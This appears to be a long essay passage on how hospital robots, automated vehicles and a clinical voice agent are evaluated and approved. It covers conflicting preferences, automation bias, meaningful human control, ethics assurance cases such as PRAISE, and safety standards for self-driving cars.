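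Other researchers have found different patterns. Bertram Malle and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that people were more willing to let a robot sacrifice one person to save four than to let a human do so. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for choosing a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accept forced medication when a human decides on it but not when a machine does, yet allow both human and robot nurses to disobey orders that would violate a patient's autonomy. A review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, cites evidence that people often react similarly to human and machine mistakes.

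The label can make a verdict harsher or milder, or leave it unchanged, so a hospital cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every score. It can measure the effect by showing the same run to two groups of evaluators and telling only one group that a porter was steering the robot by remote control. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that one AI's wrongdoing lowers people's opinion of AIs in general, so evaluators' views of other machines could also affect their verdicts.

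Evaluators who judge a decision differently because a machine made it aren't necessarily mistaken. If Sparrow is right that humans must make moral decisions, people have good reason to object to a machine that makes them, however well it behaves. Evaluators should therefore answer two questions separately: whether the robot's behaviour was acceptable, and whether software should be making that choice. Their expectations of the machine may affect both answers. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, by Myers and Everett, reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who expected artificial advisers to favour the greatest overall benefit and distrusted advisers that did.

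### Combining verdicts that conflict

Even careful evaluators who agree on the facts may want different things. Suppose a visitor is blocking the corridor, and the robot can wait, squeeze past her or ask her to move. The hospital surveys 100 people, who fall into three groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 patients | squeeze past | ask | wait |
| 35 visitors | ask | wait | squeeze past |
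| 25 staff | wait | squeeze past | ask |

The patients want their medicine quickly. The visitors don't want a robot brushing against them, and the staff are tired of hearing it talk. A majority of 65 would rather the robot squeeze past than ask, 75 would rather it ask than wait, and 60 would rather it wait than squeeze past. So whichever behaviour the hospital picks, a majority would prefer a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

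If the hospital holds two votes, their order determines the result. If the first vote is between squeezing past and asking, squeezing past wins but then loses to waiting. If the first vote is between asking and waiting, asking wins but then loses to squeezing past. Other voting rules also produce different winners. Squeezing past wins if only first choices count. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, asking wins with 110 points, against 105 for squeezing past and 85 for waiting.

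A better rule for combining people's rankings would not remove the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can meet three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too; the group's ranking of two options must not depend on what people think of a third; and no one person's ranking may always determine the group's. The theorem concerns rankings, so a method that also used the strength of people's preferences could avoid it, but somebody would then have to decide how to compare a visitor's fright with a nurse's irritation.

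Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing a procedure for combining people's views is therefore a moral decision. Designers also make moral decisions when they choose whom to ask and how to measure the answers. If the hospital counted each group equally instead of each person, all three behaviours in the example would tie on points. Baum and Slavkovik think that combining people's views still relies on moral theory, but puts it somewhere less visible, such as in a voting rule or a trained model.

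They also separate evaluating the options from assessing which are permissible. Squeezing past could win the vote even if it regularly knocked over people with walking frames. The hospital therefore needs to limit what it puts to a vote, and a majority of people who walk easily should not set that limit alone.

### Supervising a machine in motion

Some of these disagreements could be left to a person who watches the robot and decides case by case. Such a person should have what is usually called meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses a theory by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions for such control.

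- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and what effects it may have.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A hospital robot tracks the relevant reasons if it slows down for a frail patient but not for a balloon, and it could do so with nobody watching. A supervisor with a stop button may not have meaningful control if she doesn't understand the robot or cannot react in time. The theory is less helpful when reasons conflict. For example, a robot that responds to the patient waiting for adrenaline may have to disregard the visitor who wants it to slow down.

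To make the theory more practical, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties. The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain", which specifies where it ought to operate as well as where it can. People and software should have compatible representations of the situation. Nobody should bear more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system allow. Finally, what the software does should be clearly linked to people who know they are responsible for it.

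One of their examples is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself. Its driver may take her hands off the wheel but must stay alert and take over when an alarm sounds. At 50 km/h, the car covers 13.9 metres a second, so it travels 28 metres if she takes two seconds to respond. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car hits him at full speed. A driver who was already in control and responded in one second would have 11 metres left for braking and, on a dry road, would hit him at about 22 km/h. Holding the supervisor responsible for this collision would give her more responsibility than control.

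Supervisors with more time may still trust the machine too much. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested this with simulated flight tasks in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. People with a fairly reliable automated aid missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than people without one. They also followed its advice when it contradicted other instruments they had learned were completely reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong.

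People like having a machine advise and a person decide. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 participants who should decide about a child's surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by a computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone. If the doctor usually accepts the computer's advice, the most popular option may be closer to letting the computer decide than those 64 people expected. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, argues that people who relied on "moral calculators" might also come to consider fewer kinds of moral argument. He supports this with a thought experiment, and the effect would be much harder to measure than a missed tumour.

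A supervisor who fails may also take the blame for other people's decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

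In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. The operator was partly to blame, because her job was to watch the road. But the National Transportation Safety Board also faulted Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent. Companies should expect operators who rarely have to intervene to lose attention at times.

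### Human judgement over weapons

Military policy allows people to exercise their judgement well before a machine acts, whereas the EU's oversight duty is about what people can do while a system is in use. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. In 2018, the US government told other states that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgement suited every context.

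Under the American policy, a commander might exercise judgement by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. This avoids the problem of the two-second response. If she understands the weapon well, it may also satisfy the tracing condition. But she has to judge in advance, and the situation may change. In Passamonti's example, civilians gather beside an airbase after a drone has locked on to it. If the drone cannot recognise them or abort, it no longer tracks the reasons that made the commander's decision acceptable. Judging early is therefore safest where little can change before the machine acts, such as over open sea, and much less safe in a busy hospital corridor.

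International talks have not settled how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons. States hold these talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Its chair's 2025 draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term many other states prefer. States could agree to this phrase and still disagree about whether a person must approve each attack. They work by consensus, so a few governments can block a stronger text.

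### What training, better questions and more people can fix

Training helps most when evaluators can find out whether they were right. Rae and Alexander report that experts who do practice tasks and get feedback become less overconfident and less likely to consistently over- or underestimate, although it is uncertain how much this improves their forecasts. The hospital could train its evaluators on runs in which the robot clearly hits someone or blocks a doorway. Feedback on runs about which reasonable people disagree would only teach evaluators to share the trainer's opinion.

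Training people to resist automation bias has had mixed results. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that training made people less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to miss events that the automated aid had not pointed out. In automated testing, the missed events would be objectionable runs that the software clears. The hospital could reduce the problem by mixing cleared and flagged runs and not telling evaluators which are which.

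Structured questions can prevent several other errors. People mean different things by "medium likelihood", so evaluators should give numbers. Someone who has just estimated the death rate for driving a car will tend to choose too similar a figure for a motorbike. Rae and Alexander say that asking for upper and lower bounds before a best estimate reduces this anchoring. They also warn that experts give too much weight to whatever a briefing describes in most detail, and suggest letting experts look for relevant information themselves. For test runs, a form could ask how close the robot came to anyone before asking whether that was acceptable. If two evaluators give different distances, at least one should watch the run again.

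Averaging several evaluators' estimates reduces error when some estimates are too high and others too low. Suppose a robot will cause 10 injuries a year. If two experts predict 6 and 16, they are wrong by 4 and 6, but their average, 11, is wrong by only 1. If they predict 4 and 8, both are too low, and their average is wrong by 4, which is the same as the expected error from picking one of the two predictions at random. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated methods of combining experts' risk estimates, such as fuzzy logic or neural networks, are more accurate than a simple average.

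It has become clearer since then that a single extreme estimate can distort an average. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) concludes from data on experts' past estimates that their percentage errors are "very fat tailed", meaning that huge errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict. If nine experts correctly predict 2 injuries a year and a tenth predicts 200, the average is 21.8 but the median is still 2. The median is a safer summary here, although it would also hide the estimate of a lone expert who had noticed something the others had missed. The hospital should therefore ask the tenth expert for her reasons before it discards her number.

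Discussion can bring out such reasons, but it can also lead a group to adopt its most confident member's opinion. Rae and Alexander therefore recommend ensuring that minority views are heard and letting people revise their own estimates afterwards. Adding a second person does not always reduce errors. In the study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what the automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong advice.

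Surveying more people would not resolve the disagreement about the blocked corridor either. If the hospital surveyed 10,000 people and they divided in the same proportions, each behaviour would still lose to another by a large majority. The hospital would know the size of each group more precisely, but it would still have to decide what its robot should do.

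## Who decides that a system is acceptable, and on what grounds?

The hospital's evaluators may still disagree when someone has to approve or reject the robot. In many safety-critical industries, that person decides by reading an assurance case, most often a safety case. Over the past decade, engineers and philosophers, many of them at the University of York, have tried to extend assurance cases from safety to ethics.

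### From claim to evidence

Suppose the top claim in the hospital's case is that the robot is acceptably safe to carry medicines between the pharmacy and six named wards. No single test could establish that, so the engineers break it into smaller claims that they have found the important hazards, that the robot stops in time for anyone in its path, and that staff can cope when it fails. The argument explains why these claims together support the top one. The evidence for them might include a hazard analysis, braking trials on wet floors and training records. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2024) presents such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used kind of diagram. Readers can use the diagram to trace each claim to its evidence and to find claims that have none.

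Regulators in defence, aviation and healthcare often want an assurance case before they approve a system. Major accidents have encouraged the practice. The British offshore industry, for example, formally adopted safety cases after the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, as Porter and colleagues recount.

An assurance case gives "defeasible" reasons for its claim, meaning that new information could overturn them. Small doubts also add up. If the top claim depends on five independent smaller claims and the hospital is 95% confident of each, it should be only about 77% confident (0.95⁵) that all five are true.

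Whoever accepts the case has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and she should demand more of it where a mistake could kill someone. She also has to decide whether the hospital should use a robot that poses the risks described. The word "acceptably" in the top claim refers to that second decision, which braking trials can't settle. The car industry's definition of safety also depends on a moral judgement. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that safety in that industry often means the absence of unreasonable risk. The standard ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable in a certain context according to "valid societal moral concepts", which it doesn't list.

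### From an ethical position to a detector setting

Menon and Alexander (2017), in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that a safety case is deficient if it leaves out the ethics behind its decisions about risk, and proposed adding an "ethics case". Their fuller version, *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, shows how a company could get from an ethical position to a design. In one example, the company wants fewer fatal accidents because of the cost of insurance.

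1. The company writes down this aim as its ethical position.
2. It chooses a matching "risk profile", which determines the risks to reduce first. The severity profile fits here, because it puts catastrophic events ahead of commoner but milder ones.
3. It turns the profile into design requirements. The vehicle must detect objects more sensitively, even if it sometimes brakes for an object that isn't there.
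4. It gathers evidence that the vehicle meets these requirements.
5. It looks for later behaviour that conflicts with the position, for instance because the software goes on learning.

Another company might worry more about its reputation and want fewer accidents of any kind. It would choose the likelihood profile, and might make its vehicles drive more steadily even if they occasionally miss a real object. Suppose the sensitive setting leads to one death a year and 20 minor collisions, because drivers behind don't expect the braking. The steady setting leads to two deaths and 6 minor collisions, so it has fewer accidents in total (8 against 21) but twice as many deaths. As with the hospital's two speed settings, both designs may keep the overall risk as low as reasonably practicable, so the legal test may not determine which one to use.

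The company then sets all this out in an assurance case. The top claim is that the vehicle's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its environment. Further claims cover the engineers' professional conduct, the ethical position, the design, the vehicle's actual behaviour and any conflicts that emerge in use. The company might support these claims with audits, public consultations and test results.

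Menon and Alexander deliberately let the template allow selfish positions, because they want a company that puts its passengers ahead of pedestrians to admit it to both groups. They expect such a company to have particular trouble supporting the claim that its position complies with the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where the vehicle will drive. This is the template's main moral claim, and whether it is true can depend on the country. In another of their examples, a developer afraid of being the first to injure a child has its vehicles put avoiding children ahead of avoiding adults, but German law forbids giving weight to age when harm to human life is unavoidable.

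The translation from ethics to engineering can also go wrong. In one row of Menon and Alexander's table, developers who care about the environment choose the time-critical profile, which prioritises preventing immediate harms over preventing later ones. They then choose a fuel that may irritate people's lungs now over one that may damage the environment, which is the opposite of what the profile recommends. A reader can catch this mistake because each step is written down, which is a strength of the method. Menon and Alexander had not yet tried the template on a real vehicle, so nobody knows how often developers would make such mistakes or how many a regulator would catch.

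### Could anyone reasonably object?

Menon and Alexander leave the choice of ethical position to the developer, whereas Porter and colleagues specify one in their framework, PRAISE ("principles-based ethics assurance"). Under PRAISE, it is ethically acceptable to use a system if nobody affected could reasonably object to the decision to deploy it. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An objection is reasonable only if the objector is looking for terms that other people, also looking for fair terms, could accept. For example, a taxi firm's objection to automated taxis is not reasonable if the firm is purely trying to protect its monopoly.

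PRAISE takes four principles from medical ethics. Beneficence requires the system to do people some good, and non-maleficence requires it to cause no unjustified harm. Respect for human autonomy covers people's ability to live by their own reasons, which a system can undermine by deceiving them, nudging them or leaving them unable to stop it. Justice concerns how the benefits, harms and effects on autonomy are distributed, and takes priority over the other three principles. Transparency has a supporting role, since nobody can judge the distribution without reliable information about it.

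A team works through the benefits, the risks and the constraints on autonomy for each affected group, and records them in three matrices. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary automated taxi service in a city centre. This table combines some of their entries.

| Group | Possible benefit | Possible risk | Possible adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Guarantees about personal data |
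| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, filming by the vehicles' cameras | Safer street design, published air-quality data |
| Human taxi drivers | Perhaps none | Loss of work | Retraining or other jobs |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial, legal and reputational loss | Sharing some of the gains |

The team then tests the distribution of risks and benefits. No group may bear risks without any benefit, so the service cannot go ahead if it offers the taxi drivers nothing. A group that bears risk for only a minimal benefit must be compensated, and nobody close to the system may lose too much autonomy. Next, the team checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example because wheelchair users can't get into the taxis. Finally, the team and the affected groups, or their representatives, go back and forth between their principles, their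 reactions to the case and practical facts. They adjust the plan until they reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, where everyone can endorse the plan without an unpalatable compromise.

John McDermid, the engineer who wanted designers to stop thinking about moral machines, is one of the four authors. His position is consistent, because Porter and colleagues intend PRAISE to support human deliberation and insist that nobody should turn it into an algorithm.

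PRAISE has no single weight *w* for converting one kind of harm into another, and it doesn't add up the matrices. This avoids some false arithmetic, but the participants still have to decide whether retraining makes up for a lost livelihood. They may never agree, and their preferences can conflict in ways that no voting rule settles neatly. Porter and colleagues recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful companies from dominating. If the groups still disagree, somebody has to judge whose objections are reasonable, and that judgement matters more than any entry in the matrices.

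### Trying it on a telephone agent

The first real test involved Dora, a voice agent made by the British company Ufonia. Dora telephones patients after routine treatment such as cataract surgery and decides from the conversation whether they need to speak to a clinician. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, report that 12 NHS trusts had commissioned it. In one study, it flagged 94% of the patients who an ophthalmologist thought needed attention (95% confidence interval 85% to 98%). For every 100 such patients, Dora would miss about 6, and perhaps as many as 15.

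Patients mostly seemed to like the calls, and the benefits to hospitals were easy to document. In a review of 742 completed calls, 60% of patients no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. Another analysis estimated a saving of about £2,550 for 92 patients, or £28 each.

Frontline clinicians fared less well in the assessment of Dora at the four PRAISE workshops. Dora could spare them repetitive calls, or it could leave them with only the difficult patients and burn them out sooner. Trainees might lose the routine conversations they used to practise on. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little chance to refuse it. Yet it was unclear who would be liable if a clinician wrongly followed or ignored its recommendation. Kaas and colleagues feared that clinicians would become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. They also noticed a conflict between benefit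 and control, because Dora can call 80 patients at once, which is too many calls for a clinician to listen in on.

Some patients might also be disadvantaged, including those who speak little English or are uncomfortable on the telephone. The participants suggested offering everyone a human caller, giving patients a number to ring with concerns, and making clear who is responsible when a call goes wrong. A test of Dora's accuracy would not have produced these practical suggestions.

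The overall verdict is much weaker. Kaas and colleagues found no clear case of a group in an unacceptable position, but only by assuming that the limits on autonomy were not "undue", which they left as an open question. They had also not yet investigated the safety of calls made by people, so they had no baseline for judging whether 6 missed patients in 100 was good or bad. The framework is based on what affected people could reasonably reject, but its first findings came without asking most of those people. The only participants were the paper's six authors, three of whom worked for Ufonia. They planned to include patient representatives, more frontline clinicians and regulators later. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page still uses Dora as its example of the framework in action.

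In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues from the same York group tried to combine ethics and safety in one structure. They call their argument balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means it treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means it connects the social and ethical claims to the technical ones. "Grounded" means it keeps established safety engineering practices, such as demanding more evidence where the risk is greater. The ethical argument comes from PRAISE, and the technical arguments come from the group's existing methods for autonomous systems and for machine learning.

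If tests showed that the hospital robot's camera misses one walking frame in 50, a purely technical case might hide the problem in an average detection rate of 99.5%. In a combined case, the engineers would have to show how the misses affect the claim that the robot treats patients fairly, and someone could ask why the frailest patients bear most of the risk. The BIG structure, which its developer, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025), announced as a "world-first", makes it easier to see how a technical fault bears on an ethical claim, but trials are needed to establish whether it helps people make better decisions.

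### Fewer deaths, but more of them on foot

The hardest cases for any of these methods are those in which a system saves many people and endangers others. Suppose automated vehicles replace human drivers in a region, with these yearly deaths:

| | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | −50 |

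The automated vehicles pass a net-benefit test because they save 50 lives a year overall, but they fail a fairness test that forbids making any group of road users worse off, because pedestrian deaths rise by half. The European Commission's 2020 report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended a fairness rule of this kind. Giving pedestrian deaths extra weight could reconcile the two tests, but each would have to count for more than six other deaths before the vehicles failed the net-benefit test too.

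However, many pedestrians also travel by car. Suppose the region has a million residents who all walk equally often, and 800,000 of them also use cars and account for all the non-pedestrian deaths. A car user's yearly risk of death falls from 120 in a million to 55, even though walking has become more dangerous. For the 200,000 who never use a car, the risk rises from 20 in a million to 30. About 8 of the 10 additional pedestrian deaths would be among car users, whose overall risk has fallen. Those who can complain of unfairness are mainly the other 200,000 people, who suffer about two additional deaths a year and get no safer journeys in return. They may be too poor, too young or too disabled to drive.

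Under PRAISE, they seem to have a strong case that they could reasonably reject the vehicles, since they bear more risk and gain nothing. But if the region kept its human drivers, the 50 people a year who would otherwise have lived could also object. Refusing permission also affects who bears the risk, so anyone using a fairness test that treats today's distribution of risk as the neutral starting point needs to justify that choice.

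Often the region would have a third choice. Suppose the vehicles could slow down near pedestrians, and that this would result in 18 pedestrian deaths and 37 other deaths a year. Both groups would then be safer than with human drivers, so the vehicles would pass the fairness test. The total would be 55, so the original vehicles would still do better on the net-benefit test. But choosing the fairer option would now mean five more deaths a year instead of 50 more, which is much easier to defend. Before deciding whether a transfer of risk is tolerable, a regulator should therefore ask what other designs the company considered.

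### Is a lower death rate enough?

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a legal scholar, argue that the industry relies far too heavily on total harm. They accept that automated vehicles should do no more harm overall than human drivers, a condition known as positive risk balance, but say this is not enough. They give the example of a fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses, which few people would call safe. They also want vehicles to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, drive without negligence, conform to industry safety standards, and meet regulatory and ethical requirements.

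Their other objections concern measurement. When they wrote, American roads had about one death per 74 million miles of driving, and the robotaxi companies claimed between one and three million miles each. By the same reasoning as in the hospital's audit, a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. Waymo, the largest American operator, has since passed 100 million miles, but its software has changed many times over that distance. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that one bad update could undo a safety record that earlier versions earned. Rates of injuries and minor collisions can be measured sooner because these events are more common, although Koopman and Widen doubt how well they predict deaths.

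Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A new automated vehicle on dry city streets may therefore have a better safety record than the average driver, who has a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives through snow, even if its software is not good. Koopman and Widen call one version of this problem a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a new car much safer, the driving software makes it somewhat less safe, and the company credits the software with the overall improvement. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than off. The fair comparison is with a human driving the same car with the same emergency braking.

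The opposing argument is that people also die while deployment is delayed. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation. They estimated that introducing automated vehicles once they are slightly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could prevent 500,000 deaths over 50 years. Some people would even accept more deaths at first if early experience makes the vehicles much safer later.

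An invented example shows how strong that argument can look. Human drivers in a region cause 100 deaths a year. If the vehicles go on the road now, they will cause 110 a year for two years and 50 a year after that. If the region waits, it will have 100 deaths a year for five years and then 50. Early deployment therefore causes 20 extra deaths in the first two years and prevents 150 in the next three. The vehicles might never improve, in which case the region would withdraw them after two years. Even with that risk, early deployment has the better expected result if the chance that they improve is above about 13% (20 divided by 150).

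This argument depends on those forecasts, and the companies that make them profit from early deployment. The 20 people who die early are also mostly not the people who benefit, and nobody asked for their consent. Koopman and Widen add that the Uber test car's fatal crash in 2018 came well before a death would be expected at the human rate, so the early deaths are not just theoretical. Their criticisms are strong against deploying vehicles that are more dangerous than human drivers. They are weaker against Kalra and Groves, whose vehicles are already safer, except where the improvement is too small to measure or is shared unequally. Koopman and Widen cite a study in which people would tolerate vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only those a hundred times as safe. A region that waited for vehicles a hundred times as safe would be accepting a great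 many deaths in the meantime.

In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman recommends making a vehicle acceptable first and only then optimising its safety or its profits. In the invented region, that would mean ruling out any design that kills more pedestrians than human drivers do and choosing the safest of the rest. But if no design passed, the region would still have 100 deaths a year, and someone would have to decide whether to relax a requirement.

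### A company's approval and a minister's

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that there is no universally accepted criterion for "safe enough". Waymo and the British government have each adopted a procedure for deciding.

Waymo published guidelines in 2025 for approving new versions of its driving software. Its staff assess each version against several criteria, including predicted collisions, performance in staged conflicts, obedience to road rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Company managers then decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable. No US federal agency has to approve the software first, although states such as California require operating permits. The criteria cover more than a single death rate, which avoids part of Koopman and Widen's objection. But the published criteria omit most of the thresholds, and setting them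 involves much of the moral judgement.

Outsiders can at least check a system's safety record after its release. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, argue for rigorous studies of how much automated vehicles reduce injuries. They point out that the crash reports American regulators publish lack the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Publishing its mileage, as Waymo does, can help a company earn trust in its approvals.

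Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "to an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. In deciding what is acceptable, the secretary must consider a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer than they would be without them.

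| | Waymo | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's managers | The transport secretary |
| What they approve | A version of the driving software | A vehicle, for stated places and conditions |
| Standard | No unreasonable risk | As safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall |
| Who can be held to account | The company, through regulators and courts | The minister, through Parliament and the courts |

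The Act's first aim sets a higher standard than average human driving, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Suppose that the 100 deaths in the invented region would fall to 40 if every human driver were careful and competent. The automated vehicles, with 50 deaths, would make the roads safer but would still not drive as safely as the Act intends. Neither aim mentions pedestrians. Koopman and Widen note that the Law Commission's 2022 report recommended avoiding transfers of risk to vulnerable groups, and the safety principles could include such a rule.

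The government was still preparing those principles at the start of 2026. It had asked for evidence on them in summer 2025, and a wider call for evidence on the new regulations ran until March 2026. Ministers aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027. "Careful and competent" will mean little to an engineer until the principles include a way to measure it, such as testing vehicles in staged emergencies or comparing their crash rates with those of good drivers.

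The British procedure is a more legitimate way to decide for the public, because the person who accepts the risk answers to the people who bear it. Waymo's procedure is a quick way to assess each new version, and the people who carry it out know the software far better than a minister could. The two could be combined if a company prepared the assurance case and a public authority decided whether to accept it, which is roughly how regulators already treat safety cases in other industries.

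### Arguing for the answer you want

Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA, has long criticised assurance cases. She argued in 2011 that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to support a conclusion tend to notice the evidence in its favour. One example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and so treated the work largely as paperwork. They missed hazards that a competent analysis should have found.

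Ethics cases are at least as vulnerable. A braking trial can prove an engineer wrong about whether the robot will stop, but a company can usually find some reading of "undue" under which its product is acceptable. The Dora workshops are mildly encouraging, because a team that was half Ufonia employees still reported problems that the company might have preferred to leave out. However, the team was less likely to notice problems that only a patient would think of.

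Defenders reply that an explicit argument gives critics something to challenge, unlike a manager's private confidence, but this helps only if somebody challenges it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to read, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger. A hospital could go further by paying a second team to argue that the robot is unacceptable, and by writing down before the trials which results would make it reject the robot. Both measures cost little compared with the robot and address the bias more directly than a better diagram would.

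Another criticism is that matrices and diagrams make contested values look like measurements. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot rank a patient's health, a clinician's skills and a loss of autonomy on one scale. If a team rates all three "medium", a hurried manager may think they balance. Porter and colleagues say that researchers have not yet settled how to measure several of the quantities their framework needs.

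Porter and colleagues answer that a team can record its uncertainty in the matrices and take it into account when it deliberates. Removing the matrices would not remove the comparison, since a hospital that approves a robot has decided that its benefits justify its risks, even if it wrote nothing down. This is a good reason to keep the comparison, but it does not justify vague or invented scores. The team could instead state in the assurance case how far the conclusion depends on the disputed value. For the two speed settings, the team could write that the fast one has the lower total burden only if a serious harm counts for more than 15 minor ones, and name the person who decided that it does. A nurse who thinks the right number is 10 would then know what she disagrees with and whom to tell.
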